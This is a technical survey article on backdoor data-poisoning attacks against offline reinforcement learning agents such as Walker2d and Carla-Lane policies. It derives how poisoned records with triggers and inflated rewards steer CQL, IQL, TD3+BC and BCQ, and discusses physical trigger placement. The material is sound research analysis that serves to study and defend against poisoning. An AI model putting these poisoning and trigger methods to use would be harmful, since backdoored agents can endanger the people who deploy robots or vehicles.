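# Backdoor poisoning of conservative offline reinforcement learning (CQL, IQL, TD3+BC)

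## Offline reinforcement learning and what a backdoor attack on it tries to do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by collecting rewards. In the usual, online form, the agent tries actions in an environment and adjusts according to the rewards it receives. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset of previously logged behavior and acts in the environment only after training. This suits robots, cars and medicine, where experiments can be expensive or hurt people. It also makes the agent depend on a dataset that its developers may simply have downloaded.

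A backdoor attack exploits that dependence. The attacker alters part of the dataset so that the trained agent behaves well until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in its observations. The agent then takes actions that earn little reward. *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) described the first backdoor attack on offline reinforcement learning. The standard offline algorithms are an interesting target because they are conservative, meaning they are designed to avoid actions that the data do not support. It is not obvious whether this conservatism hinders or helps an attacker who can alter the data.

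### One task: the Walker2d robot

Walker2d is a simulated robot, a torso on two legs, that moves in a vertical plane inside the physics simulator MuJoCo. At each timestep, the agent receives an observation of 17 numbers (positions, angles and velocities of the body parts) and outputs an action of six numbers, the torques at the hips, knees and ankles. The simulator then computes how the body moves and returns a reward, a single number that is larger when the robot moves farther forward. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps but ends early if the robot falls. In reinforcement learning theory, the state is everything about the present that matters for the future. Walker2d's 17 numbers are close enough to this that "state" and "observation" can be used interchangeably.

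A policy $\pi$ is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into probabilities over actions. The return is the total reward over an episode. During training, algorithms usually work with a discounted return,

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. For evaluation, researchers set $\gamma$ to 1 and average over many episodes (100 in BAFFLE), so a published Walker2d return of 3,507 is a plain sum of rewards.

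The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. It matters because reward and consequences can come apart. Lunging forward may earn a good reward now and a fall five steps later, and the Q-value has to count the fall. Most of the algorithms discussed here learn Q-values from records, where one record is a logged step: observation $s$, action $a$, reward $r$ and next observation $s'$. Each record supplies one approximate equation:

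$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma\, Q(s',a').$$

Here $a'$ is the action the policy would take in $s'$. The right-hand side is the target, and the gap between the two sides is the temporal difference (TD) error. Training shrinks this gap over millions of records while moving the policy toward actions with higher Q-values.

### Why fixed data inflate the value of untried actions

The log fixes $s$, $a$, $r$ and $s'$, but the policy in training chooses $a'$, which may be a combination of torques that nobody tried in that position. The neural network still outputs a value for it, but that value is an extrapolation, too high for some untried actions and too low for others. Because the policy moves toward the actions with the highest values, it favors the overestimated ones. The inflated value then enters the target for the preceding record, and through it the targets for earlier records. An online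 agent would correct the estimate by trying the action, falling over and logging the poor result, but an offline agent can't try the action.

In *UBA-ORL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this problem distributional shift and treat it as the central difficulty of the field. It can make an agent perform worse than one acting at random. In *D4RL*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) ran soft actor-critic, a strong online algorithm, on fixed data from HalfCheetah, another simulated robot. It scored −4.3 on a scale where 0 is an agent acting at random and 100 is an expert. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), an algorithm designed for fixed data, scored 44.4 on the same dataset.

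Researchers responded with two ideas, pessimism and behavior regularization. Pessimism lowers the estimated value of actions the dataset does not support, so the policy moves toward an untried action only if its estimated value is otherwise very high. Behavior regularization keeps the policy close to the logged actions, whatever the value estimates are. CQL penalizes the values of unsupported actions, and implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns values only from logged actions. TD3+BC adds an imitation term to an online algorithm, and batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) picks among actions proposed by a generative model of the log.

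These defenses assume that the learner can estimate an action's value if the action appears in the dataset. Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CS-GBA* that this presumes a benign dataset. Someone who can add records to the dataset can also add the actions they want the learner to treat as supported.

### The datasets

The main experiments use D4RL, the benchmark collection that Fu and colleagues released in 2020. It is still the default in the field according to Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Minari*, who maintain a newer library for sharing such data. Gong and colleagues used four of its datasets:

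| Task | D4RL dataset | Records | Observation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | hopper-medium-expert | 2,000,000 | 11 numbers | 3 numbers |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | halfcheetah-medium | 1,000,000 | 17 numbers | 6 numbers |
| Walker2d | walker2d-medium | 1,000,000 | 17 numbers | 6 numbers |
| Carla-Lane (driving) | carla-lane | 100,000 | 48×48 color image | 2 numbers |

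To make a "medium" dataset, Fu and colleagues trained a policy online, stopped early, and logged a million steps of it acting. A "medium-expert" dataset mixes equal amounts of expert and suboptimal data. In Carla-Lane, the agent sees the road from the driver's position and must stay in its lane on a figure-eight course. A hand-designed controller generated the data for this task.

D4RL defines its medium datasets as data from a single half-trained policy, so Zhao and colleagues are wrong to describe them as a mixture of expert and suboptimal trajectories. The error matters for the attacks because a single half-trained policy takes a fairly narrow range of actions in any given state. Most bad actions an attacker could insert will therefore look different from the actions recorded in similar states. In a real mixture, they would be harder to distinguish.

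The choice of dataset also limits comparison between papers. For Hopper, Gong and colleagues and Wang and colleagues poisoned the medium-expert data, while Zhao and colleagues poisoned the medium data. The best unpoisoned Hopper agent in BAFFLE earns 3,559, while Zhao and colleagues give a benign level of around 2,000 for CQL, so raw Hopper returns from the two papers are not directly comparable. Gong and colleagues say they chose the dataset with the highest returns for each task, but this does not fit HalfCheetah, where CQL scores 62.4 on medium-expert data and 44.4 on medium in Fu and colleagues' benchmark.

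### Who alters the data, and who shows the trigger

The attacker in BAFFLE is anyone who can change the dataset before developers train on it: the provider, a maintainer, or a stranger who downloads a public dataset, edits it and publishes the result. Zhao and colleagues define the attacker's limits more exactly, allowing changes to the observation, action and reward in a small share of the records but not to the training code, its settings or the environment. Wang and colleagues, who study a backdoor that a later data-deletion request activates, assume the attacker is only one of many contributors to a pooled dataset.

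The attack requires no unusual access. With the Minari library, one command publishes a dataset to the Hugging Face Hub, a public repository for models and data, and the author's name is optional. As a partial remedy, Younis and colleagues publish the script that generated each of the 338 Minari datasets they host, so users can often regenerate the data instead of trusting a copy. But a script can't regenerate data recorded from human demonstrators or physical robots. Gong and colleagues recommend that owners publish a hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if anyone edits it. Users can then detect tampering by a third party, but not poisoning that happened before the hash was computed, whether by the owner or through a contribution the owner accepted.

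After poisoning the data, the attacker must also present the trigger to the trained agent once the developers have tested and deployed it. In simulation this takes one line of code, because the evaluation script overwrites part of the observation. For the three robot tasks, BAFFLE's trigger sets three velocity readings to their median values in the dataset. On a physical walker, such readings would come from joint sensors and the software that processes them. The attacker would have to feed those sensors a false signal, change the readings before they reach the policy, or push the robot so that all three velocities reach the chosen values at the same time.

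The obstacles Wang and colleagues list are tamper-evident hardware, redundant sensors, estimates that combine several sensors, and detectors that reject physically inconsistent readings. They conclude that poisoning the data at the upload stage is more reliable, since a contributor can type the trigger values straight into the logged trajectories. That argument applies only to planting the backdoor, and in their threat model the attacker still injects the trigger at deployment. An attacker with write access to a robot's sensor feed could also do a good deal of harm to an unpoisoned robot, but with a backdoor, a few ordinary-looking values may be enough.

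An attacker can tamper with camera input more easily. BAFFLE's trigger for Carla-Lane is a white 4×4-pixel patch in the top left corner of the image, covering less than 1% of it. Gong and colleagues suggest that an attacker could put a small sign on the road. A speck on the lens would match the trigger more closely, because it would stay in one place like the patch in the training data, while a sign would grow and move across the image as the car approached.

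An experiment on a physical robot gives some idea of how much less effective an attack becomes when the attacker controls only part of the observation. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained navigation policies for a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser range scanner. The attacker could place a printed patch on the floor but could not control the scanner readings. Three earlier attacks, each poisoning 5% of the training steps, produced the attacker's intended behavior in 21.3% to 57.0% of trials. Huang and colleagues designed an attack for this situation that used a varied family of patches during training, and it reached 83.5%. These agents learned online, so the percentages do not carry over to offline learners, but a trigger that fills only part of an offline learner's observation also has to work alongside whatever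 the other sensors read.

### What the attacker wants the policy to learn

Gong and colleagues write the attacker's goal as one expression with two parts:

$$\min \sum_{s} \mathrm{Dist}\big[\pi(s), \pi_n(s)\big] + \sum_{s} \mathrm{Dist}\big[\pi(s+\delta), \pi_w(s)\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy of the poisoned agent, $\pi_n$ is that of a normal agent, and $\pi_w$ is that of a weak agent trained to minimize return. "Dist" is a distance between two distributions over actions. $s+\delta$ is the observation with the trigger in it, although in Walker2d the trigger overwrites three of the observation's 17 numbers rather than adding to them. The left-hand sum expresses the attacker's goal that the agent behave normally on untouched observations, and the right-hand sum expresses the goal that the trigger make it do what the weak agent would do in the same situation. Any behavior that loses reward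 is enough, so the attack does not target a particular accident.

The attacker cannot carry out this minimization because the victim runs the training. The attacker controls only the contents of some records, and the obvious approach of inserting the trigger into good records and cutting their rewards does not work. In Walker2d, for example, the learner may well come to assign a low value to the logged torques when the trigger is present, but the altered records contain no information about which of the many other torque combinations would be worse. The policy may therefore settle on a slightly different way of walking. This is especially likely with behavior regularization, which keeps the policy near the logged actions, since those actions are good.

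To teach a specific bad action, the attacker has to supply an example of it with a high reward attached. Searching the dataset for actions with low rewards is a poor way to find one, as Gong and colleagues note, because a reasonable policy produced the data. A low reward in such a log may only mean that the robot was just getting going. They ask the weak agent instead. Each poisoned record in BAFFLE has the form

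$$\langle s+\delta,\; a_w,\; r_h \rangle,$$

where $a_w$ is the weak agent's action in state $s$ and $r_h$ is a reward higher than 75% of those in the clean dataset. The poison fraction is the share of the training dataset that consists of such records. Gong and colleagues choose the records at random and replace them in place, so the dataset keeps its original size.

### Measuring the damage

Clean return is the poisoned agent's average total reward per episode when no trigger appears. Triggered return is the same average when the evaluator shows the trigger on a stated schedule. The definition must include the schedule because showing the trigger for a whole episode is a different attack from showing it for a twentieth of a second.

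Researchers present the trigger on one of two schedules. In the first, it appears for a single step at regular intervals, every 10, 20 or 50 steps in BAFFLE. In the second, it appears once, for 5, 10 or 20 consecutive steps from a random starting point. In a 1,000-step episode, an interval of 50 and a run of 20 both produce 20 triggered steps, so scattered and concentrated triggers can be compared fairly using that pair. Gong and colleagues call a 20-step trigger 5% of the total timesteps in their introduction, but it is 2% of a full robot episode and about 10% of a Carla-Lane episode, which averages 200 steps. An episode that ends early can cut a run short, as Wang and colleagues mention, so the trigger may appear for fewer steps than scheduled.

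There are two ways to turn a pair of returns into a percentage. Gong and colleagues first rescale each return so that the weakest agent for the task scores 0 and the best agent trained on clean data scores 1, and then take the relative change. Take CQL on Walker2d with a poison fraction of 10% and a 20-step trigger. The clean return is 3,507 and the triggered return 1,656; the weakest agent earns 137 and the best clean agent 3,596. The rescaled returns are

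$$\frac{3507-137}{3596-137} = 0.974 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1656-137}{3596-137} = 0.439,$$

which makes a normalized drop of 54.9%. The plain percentage drop, which Wang and colleagues use, leaves out the rescaling:

$$\frac{3507-1656}{3507} = 52.8\%.$$

A little algebra shows how close the two measures are. The best agent's return cancels out of the normalized version, leaving

$$\frac{\text{clean return} - \text{triggered return}}{\text{clean return} - \text{weak agent's return}}.$$

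The only real difference between the two measures is that the normalized drop includes the weak agent's return in the denominator. They match only when that return is zero, although Wang and colleagues state that their measure matches the one in BAFFLE. On Walker2d, the weak agent's return is slightly positive, so the normalized drop is slightly larger than the plain drop. On HalfCheetah, the weak agent runs backward and its return is −374, so the normalized drop is smaller. For CQL under the same 20-step trigger, the normalized drop is 58.9% and the plain drop is 63.6%.

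The gap between the two measures is only a few points for a competent agent and hardly matters, but it can be very large when the clean return is near zero. The offline version of soft actor-critic never learns to drive in Carla-Lane, where its clean return of −16 falls to −135 under the trigger. That is a drop of 94% by BAFFLE's measure, but more than 700% by Wang and colleagues' formula, which divides by the absolute value of the clean return. Neither figure is much use for judging a backdoor, because the agent could not do the task to begin with.

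Both measures also divide by a quantity that the poisoning can shrink. If an attack cuts a Walker2d agent's clean return from 3,500 to 500 and its triggered return to 250, the plain drop is 50%, but most of the damage is there without any trigger, and a developer would notice it in the first test run. A percentage drop therefore needs to be reported with the clean return of an agent trained on unpoisoned data and a check that the trigger alone has little effect on that agent.

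## How each cautious learner responds to a poisoned record

An offline learner treats a poisoned record like any other. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018), which introduced BCQ, proves that with finitely many states and actions, Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the best values for the world the dataset describes. In that world, the probability of each outcome equals its frequency in the log. If the log shows a walker kicking backward and keeping up a good pace, then kicking backward is a good way to walk in that world.

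The calculations below use the training objectives of CQL, IQL, TD3+BC and BCQ to derive how strongly each learner comes to prefer the bad action. They use round numbers and are not experimental results.

### Where the false value comes from

Suppose a walker earns 3 points per step and can keep going indefinitely. With $\gamma = 0.99$, every state has value $3/(1-0.99) = 300$. The attacker takes one record from this walk, writes the trigger into the observation to produce the triggered state $\tilde{s}$, replaces the good action $a_g$ with the weak agent's action $a_w$, and raises the reward from 3 to 4.

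The next observation also matters. Zhao and colleagues leave it as it was. Gong and colleagues write their records as observation, action and reward only, so their notation does not settle the question, but an attacker who edits just those three fields leaves the next observation alone too. It then shows a robot that is still on its feet, because it comes from the good action. The learner's target for the poisoned record is therefore

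$$4 + 0.99 \times 300 = 301.$$

Suppose the bad action would have earned 1 point and knocked the robot over, ending the episode. Its true value would be 1, so the record overstates it by 300 points. The raised reward accounts for 3 of those points, and the next state accounts for the other 297. A single bad action rarely does that much harm, so 297 is an upper limit, but the next state is still likely to account for most of the overstatement.

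The comparison changes if the alternative is the original good action, whose target is $3 + 297 = 300$. Both actions are recorded with the same next state, so its value cancels out and the bad action's target is higher by 1. Keeping the next state hides the harm that the bad action does, while raising the reward favors that action, but only weakly, because a neural network may not reliably learn a difference of 1 between values near 300.

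A larger reward would help, but it enters the target only once. Zhao and colleagues describe their raised reward as the maximum in their text but as the 75th percentile in their algorithm listing. Either way, the edge is only the difference between that reward and an ordinary one.

The false value grows much more when the attacker alters whole episodes, so that the next observation contains the trigger as well. The value of the next state then includes its own raised reward, and so on down the run. If each of $n$ consecutive records has its reward raised by 1, the edge of the first one is

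$$1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} = \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}.$$

This comes to 18 points for a run of 20 records, 63 for a run of 100, and nearly 100 for a full 1,000-step episode. Separating the three sources gives:

| Source of false value | Overstatement of the bad action's true value | Edge over the original good action |
|---|---|---|
| Raised reward | 3 | 1 |
| Next state kept from the good action | up to 297 | 0 |
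| Poisoned next states, run of 20 | a further 17 | 17 |
| Poisoned next states, run of 100 | a further 62 | 62 |
| Poisoned next states, full episode | a further 99 | 99 |

This compounding requires the learner to distinguish triggered next states from normal ones. If it cannot, it gives both the same value, so a poisoned next state does not add to the effect.

Attackers who pick records at random get almost no compounding. Some data loaders take each next observation from the following row of the file, so adding the trigger to one observation also adds it to the previous record's next state. But at a poison fraction of 10%, only a tenth of the poisoned records would be followed by another poisoned record, so the edge would grow only from 1 to $1/(1-0.99 \times 0.1) = 1.11$.

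### How much of the data disagrees with the attacker

Among the records that the learner treats as being in the same state, the share $q$ that contain the bad action matters as much as the false value.

If the trigger makes the state unlike any normal one, the bad action is the only action logged there, so $q = 1$ however small the poison fraction is, as long as the network has enough poisoned records to learn the pattern. If the triggered state looks like normal ones, the ordinary records nearby lower $q$. If the learner cannot detect the trigger at all, $q$ equals the poison fraction, which is 0.1 in BAFFLE's main setting.

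In that extreme case there is also no backdoor, because a policy that cannot detect the trigger acts the same way with and without it. Any harm from the poison therefore shows up in the clean return too. Real triggers lie in between. In BAFFLE's Walker2d trigger, for example, each velocity value is ordinary by itself, so the network has to detect the combination.

### CQL: the penalty depends on what the log contains

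Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the Q-network on

$$\min_Q\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a) - \text{target})^2\big].$$

Here $\pi_\beta(a|s)$ is the share of the records in state $s$ that contain action $a$. The last term is the usual squared TD error. The log-sum-exp is close to the highest Q-value in the state, so minimizing the bracket lowers the Q-values of the highest-valued actions and raises those of the logged actions. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of this pessimism.

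If a table holds the Q-values, with one entry per state and action, each update can be written out exactly:

$$Q(s,a) = \text{target} - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)} - 1\right).$$

CQL lowers the values of actions drawn from a distribution $\mu$, taken here to be the learner's own policy. An action loses value if the policy takes it more often than it appears in the log, and gains value if the policy takes it less often. Kumar and colleagues point out the second effect.

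If a trigger makes the state distinct, $q = 1$. While the policy takes the bad action half the time, the penalty is $\alpha(0.5 - 1)$, a bonus of $0.5\alpha$. With $\alpha = 5$, one of the settings Kumar and colleagues tried, the value of the bad action is then 303.5. Once the policy always takes the bad action, the penalty is zero and the value is 301. No record in this state contains any other action, so no TD error keeps the value of the good action up, and CQL keeps lowering it for as long as the policy gives that action any probability.

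Without pessimism, the attacker could not count on this result. The network would extrapolate from normal strides and estimate the good action's value in $\tilde{s}$ at about 300, so close to the bad action's 301 that small errors would determine which ranked higher. CQL removes this uncertainty by lowering the good action's estimated value, because that action now lacks support in the data.

Kumar and colleagues' diagnostic plots on Hopper data suggest that trained networks behave this way. They drew random actions, took the highest Q-value among them, and subtracted the Q-value of the logged action. The difference was generally negative for CQL, meaning that the logged action had a higher Q-value than any of the random ones. It was generally positive for BEAR, an earlier method that constrains only the policy.

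The calculation goes against the attacker when the triggered state looks normal and $q = 0.1$. A policy that always takes the bad action uses it ten times as often as the log does, so the penalty is $\alpha(1/0.1 - 1) = 9\alpha$. With $\alpha = 5$ the bad action falls to 256, while the good action, which the policy now never takes, rises to 305. The policy moves back toward the good action and settles where the two values are equal. If $\Delta$ is the bad action's edge in target value, it then takes the bad action with probability

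$$p = q + \frac{q(1-q)\,\Delta}{\alpha},$$

up to a maximum of 1. With an edge of 1 point, $p$ is 11.8%, barely more than the bad action's share of the log. To make the policy take the bad action every time, the edge would have to be at least $\alpha/q = 50$, which means writing a reward of 53 into a log where ordinary steps earn 3. Even a crude check on the range of rewards would catch that. A policy that maximized CQL's penalized value directly, instead of following the current Q-values, would need an edge twice as large.

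Weaker pessimism changes the result substantially. The same 1-point edge brings $p$ to 19% at $\alpha = 1$ and to 100% at $\alpha = 0.1$. CQL's behavior in its standard robot settings is therefore hard to predict, because Kumar and colleagues let the algorithm tune $\alpha$ during training. There, $\alpha$ rises when the bracketed gap, averaged over the dataset, exceeds 10, and otherwise falls toward zero. An attacker or defender would have to log $\alpha$ during a run to know which of these results to expect.

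Kumar and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, CQL's policy is at most slightly worse than the policy that produced the data. This safety guarantee assumes that the logged rewards and outcomes for each action stay close to the true averages, and poisoning breaks that assumption. Even if the guarantee held, it would protect little, because in a distinct triggered state the policy that produced the data is the weak agent.

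### IQL: weighted imitation

In CQL the learner's policy chooses the next action that enters the target. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid asking for the value of any unlogged action. They add a network $V(s)$ for the value of a state and train it on the logged actions with a lopsided squared error:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2\,\big], \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

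With $\tau = 0.7$, their setting for the robot tasks, actions whose Q-value lies above $V$ count 0.7 and those below count 0.3. $V$ therefore settles somewhat above the average logged action. The Q-network learns from the target $r + \gamma V(s')$. Finally, the policy imitates the logged actions by maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\,\log \pi(a|s)\,\big],$$

so that an action with a larger advantage $Q - V$ counts for more. Kostrikov and colleagues use $\beta = 3$ and cap each weight at 100.

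For a poisoned record with a distinct trigger, IQL's target gives $Q(\tilde{s}, a_w) = 301$. Since $a_w$ is the only action logged at $\tilde{s}$, $V(\tilde{s})$ is also 301, so the advantage is 0 and the weight is $e^0 = 1$. The policy imitates the bad action because there is no other action to imitate. The raised reward cancels out of the advantage, so IQL would learn the same action if the attacker had left the reward at 3 or cut it to zero.

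When the bad action has a 10% share, the reward does matter. The nine ordinary records for every poisoned one outvote it unless its weight is more than nine times theirs, which requires

$$e^{3\Delta} > 9, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \Delta > \frac{\ln 9}{3} = 0.73.$$

At this threshold, $V$ is 0.15 above the good action's value and 0.58 below the bad action's, which gives them weights of 0.64 and 5.7. The threshold rises slowly as the share falls, to 0.98 for a share of 5% and 1.53 for 1%. Below 1%, the weights of the poisoned records start to reach their cap of 100. The poisoned records can then outweigh the ordinary ones only if the ordinary records' weights shrink, so a share of 0.5% needs an edge of about 20.

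The policy shifts gradually from the good action to the bad one as the edge grows, because Kostrikov and colleagues use a Gaussian policy whose mean is a weighted average of the logged actions. The mean is halfway between the two actions at the threshold edge of 0.73 and 90% of the way to the bad action at an edge of about 1.5.

These thresholds are in the units of the rewards the learner trains on. For IQL, Kostrikov and colleagues divide the raw rewards by the difference in return between the best and worst trajectories in the dataset. On raw rewards, an edge of 1 point would give the bad action 69% of the total weight. If the rewards were a quarter of the size, it would get 19%. Dividing the rewards by several thousand, with no further scaling, would leave every weight close to 1 and the bad action with its original 10%. Any constant that an implementation multiplies back in therefore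 determines how exposed IQL is to a minority of poisoned records. Removing the normalization also hurts performance on clean data, where *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports a 17.2% drop in IQL's total return.

IQL promotes rare actions by design. Kostrikov and colleagues demonstrate this in a small maze, using one optimal trajectory and 99 random ones. With $\tau = 0.95$, IQL's estimated values closely matched those of the best possible policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the aim as valuing better-than-average actions while staying inside the support of the dataset. A poisoned action with a raised reward is inside that support and looks better than average.

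### TD3+BC: an average of the logged actions

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed very little in TD3, an online algorithm with a deterministic policy. They rescaled the observations and added an imitation term, so that the policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2\big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha}{\text{average } |Q|},$$

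with $\alpha = 2.5$. This $\alpha$ works in the opposite direction to the one in CQL, since a larger value means less caution. Dividing by the average Q-value keeps the two terms comparable whatever the scale of the rewards.

The Q-network has no defense against the poisoned record. TD3 trains two Q-networks and uses the lower estimate in the target, but this doesn't help here because both networks train on the same poisoned record and fit the same value of 301. Using the lower estimate protects against values that one network has inflated by chance.

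The rest depends on the imitation term. Take a single torque, scaled to run from −1 to 1, for which the good action is 0.5 and the bad action is −1. If the trigger is distinct, every logged action in the triggered state is −1, so the imitation penalty is lowest there. Moving back to 0.5 would raise the penalty by $1.5^2 = 2.25$. With an average Q-value of 300, $\lambda$ is $1/120$, so the Q-value of the good action would have to exceed that of the bad one by more than $2.25 \times 120 = 270$ points to justify the full move. A smaller gap might move the policy part of the way. But even a Q-network that had somehow learned a mostly accurate value for the bad action would have difficulty overriding the imitation term.

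With a 10% share, the imitation term is smallest at the average of the logged actions:

$$0.1 \times (-1) + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.35.$$

The policy outputs a slightly weakened version of the good torque. The bad action would beat this compromise only if its Q-value were about 219 points higher, and the poisoned record gives it an advantage of 1 point. TD3+BC should therefore be very hard to corrupt with a minority of records. The poison would instead cause a small error in every normal step, because a learner that cannot detect the trigger applies 0.35 everywhere.

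### BCQ: choosing among proposals

BCQ, by Fujimoto and colleagues, instead limits the policy with a generative model trained to propose actions like those logged in the current state. A second network adjusts each proposal slightly, and the agent takes the one with the highest Q-value. If the trigger is distinct, all the proposals resemble the bad action, so the agent has no better one to choose.

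BCQ also looks weak when the bad action is in the minority. The generative model should propose it about as often as it occurs in the log, so at least one of ten proposals will be the bad action 65% of the time if its share is 10%, and 10% of the time if its share is 1%. BCQ then selects it if the Q-network rates it even slightly above the other proposals. Unlike the other three learners, BCQ does not require a larger advantage for a rare action than for a common one. These estimates assume that the generative model reproduces rare actions faithfully, but a real one may blur them into the common ones.

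### Does CQL recognize poisoned actions as unsupported?

Zhao and colleagues built their attack, CS-GBA, on a different account of CQL. They argue that CQL's penalty will suppress a bad action it treats as out-of-distribution, even if that action has a high reward. To avoid this, they keep their bad actions close to the logged ones.

The argument fails if taken literally, because CQL has no separate model of normal behavior for judging actions. Kumar and colleagues stress that it does not need to estimate the policy that produced the data. CQL pushes up the value of actions in the dataset, including the poisoned one. Where the trigger makes the state distinct, the table calculation gives the bad action a bonus and lowers the value of the good one.

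The claim can be partly rescued, because CQL uses a neural network and not a table. A training step on one state also changes the Q-values of similar states. Kumar and colleagues analyze this with a standard approximation for small training steps. In their analysis, the pessimism term changes the bad action's value by

$$-\eta\,\alpha \sum_{s,a} d(s)\,\big[\pi(a|s)-\pi_\beta(a|s)\big]\,K\big((s,a),(\tilde{s},a_w)\big),$$

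where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $d(s)$ is how common state $s$ is in the data, and $K$ measures how strongly a step on one state-action pair moves the Q-value of another. Suppose some of the bad action's false value leaks into nearby normal states, and the policy starts to take the bad action there. No record in those states supports it, so CQL pushes it down, and through $K$ the push carries over to the triggered state.

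A rough model shows how large this effect could be. Let $\kappa$ be how much a normal record counts in the triggered state, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a triggered record). With a poison fraction $\varepsilon$, the bad action's effective share there is

$$q = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\,\kappa}.$$

| Poison fraction | κ = 1 | κ = 0.1 | κ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 53% | 92% |
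| 5% | 5% | 34% | 84% |
| 1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |

At a poison fraction of 10%, the penalty on a policy that always takes the bad action is $9\alpha\kappa$. With $\alpha = 5$, that is 45 points if the network cannot distinguish triggered states from normal ones ($\kappa = 1$), but only 0.45 points if $\kappa = 0.01$. So CQL can suppress a poisoned action only to the extent that the network treats triggered states like normal ones.

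This version of the argument gives a reason for Zhao and colleagues' constraint. An action close to those logged in neighboring states has some support there, so CQL lowers its value less, but such an action probably also does less damage. The constraint does not seem necessary, however, because in their ablation an unconstrained bad action still reduced CQL's Walker2d return from 3,284 to 994 when the trigger appeared every ten steps.

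### Predictions

The calculations imply that more caution pulls the policy toward the actions logged in the current state, including any the attacker inserted. More caution helps the attacker when the trigger is easy to recognize and hinders the attacker otherwise.

A direct test would vary the strength of pessimism or imitation while holding the poisoned data fixed. In their ablations, Zhao and colleagues varied the choice of records, the trigger and the bad action, but not CQL's $\alpha$. Fujimoto and Gu varied TD3+BC's $\alpha$ from 1 to 4, but only on clean data. Values of 2 and 3 performed about equally well, while 1 and 4 did worse on some tasks. The same sweep could therefore be repeated on poisoned data without ruining the agent's normal performance.

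If the trigger is distinct, an attack should not need a larger poison fraction against a more cautious learner, and it may need a smaller one. In the single-torque example, the Q-value gap required to return TD3+BC fully to the good action grows from 169 points at $\alpha = 4$ to 675 at $\alpha = 1$. The drop under the trigger should be larger when the learner relies more heavily on imitation.

If the network confuses triggered states with normal ones, stronger pessimism should protect CQL. The share of bad actions needed to take over the policy completely is $\alpha/\Delta$, so doubling $\alpha$ doubles it. For IQL, the edge a bad action needs grows only with the logarithm of the odds against it, so IQL should be more exposed than CQL when the share of bad actions is small, at least until the cap on the weights takes effect. In this situation, BCQ should be the easiest of the four to corrupt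 and TD3+BC the hardest, and any success the attacker has should also lower the clean return.

An attack that leaves the clean return intact and still causes a large drop must therefore use a trigger that the network recognizes. The raised reward should then hardly matter, and restoring the original rewards in the poisoned records should undo little of the damage. That result would fit the finding that pessimistic agents often perform well after training on wrong rewards. If restoring the rewards removed the backdoor, the explanation based on imitation and support would be wrong, at least for that learner.

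Altering consecutive steps and their next observations should give the bad action a much larger edge than altering the same number of scattered steps, but the learner would see the trigger in fewer kinds of situations. The larger edge should therefore help the attack most against CQL and IQL when ordinary records outnumber the poisoned ones, and add little where no other action competes with the bad one.

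## Training an agent to fail, and why pessimism can prevent it

The attacker trains the weak agent that supplies BAFFLE's bad actions by running an ordinary offline learner with its objective reversed. This is equivalent to replacing each reward $r$ with $-r$, so the policy moves toward the actions with the lowest expected return.

The learner has to minimize the return, not just the next reward. The walker from before earns 3 points per step, and its future is worth 300. Suppose that braking sharply earns only 1 point now but lets the robot recover, so the total falls only to 298. A lunge that earns 4 points a step for five steps and ends in a fall reduces the total to about 20, even though its immediate reward is higher.

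### Where the idea came from

*BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed et al., 2021) trained agents to lose two-player games between simulated robots, such as sumo wrestling and a race to opposite finish lines. The attacker is a developer who supplies the trained agent, and the trigger is an action by the opponent, such as standing still. The victim's network remembers the trigger only for a limited time, so the victim has to lose quickly. Doing nothing can be a slow way to lose. In the race between four-legged robots, for example, a motionless robot blocks its opponent's path.

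Wang and colleagues therefore fixed the opponent's policy and trained a failing agent online to maximize

$$\sum_t \gamma^t (c - r_t),$$

where $c$ is a negative constant that penalizes every extra step. The resulting agents lost in 12.2% to 51.3% fewer steps than agents that took no action.

Gong and colleagues acknowledge borrowing this idea but argue that online training would not suit their attack. A walker that learns online to minimize its return soon falls at the start of every episode, so it gets almost no practice in mid-stride, where most of the observations the attacker wants to poison occur. A logged dataset contains plenty of mid-stride observations.

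This is a good reason to prefer offline data, but the paper's claim that the method "cannot be applied to online RL" is too strong. BackdooRL's failing agents learned online and took over in the middle of a game. An attacker with a simulator could also start training episodes from logged positions. The clearer advantage of offline training is that it requires only the dataset.

### How weak are BAFFLE's weak agents?

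| Task | Best clean agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 252 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,706 | −374 |
| Walker2d | 3,596 | 137 |
| Carla-Lane | 440 | −143 |

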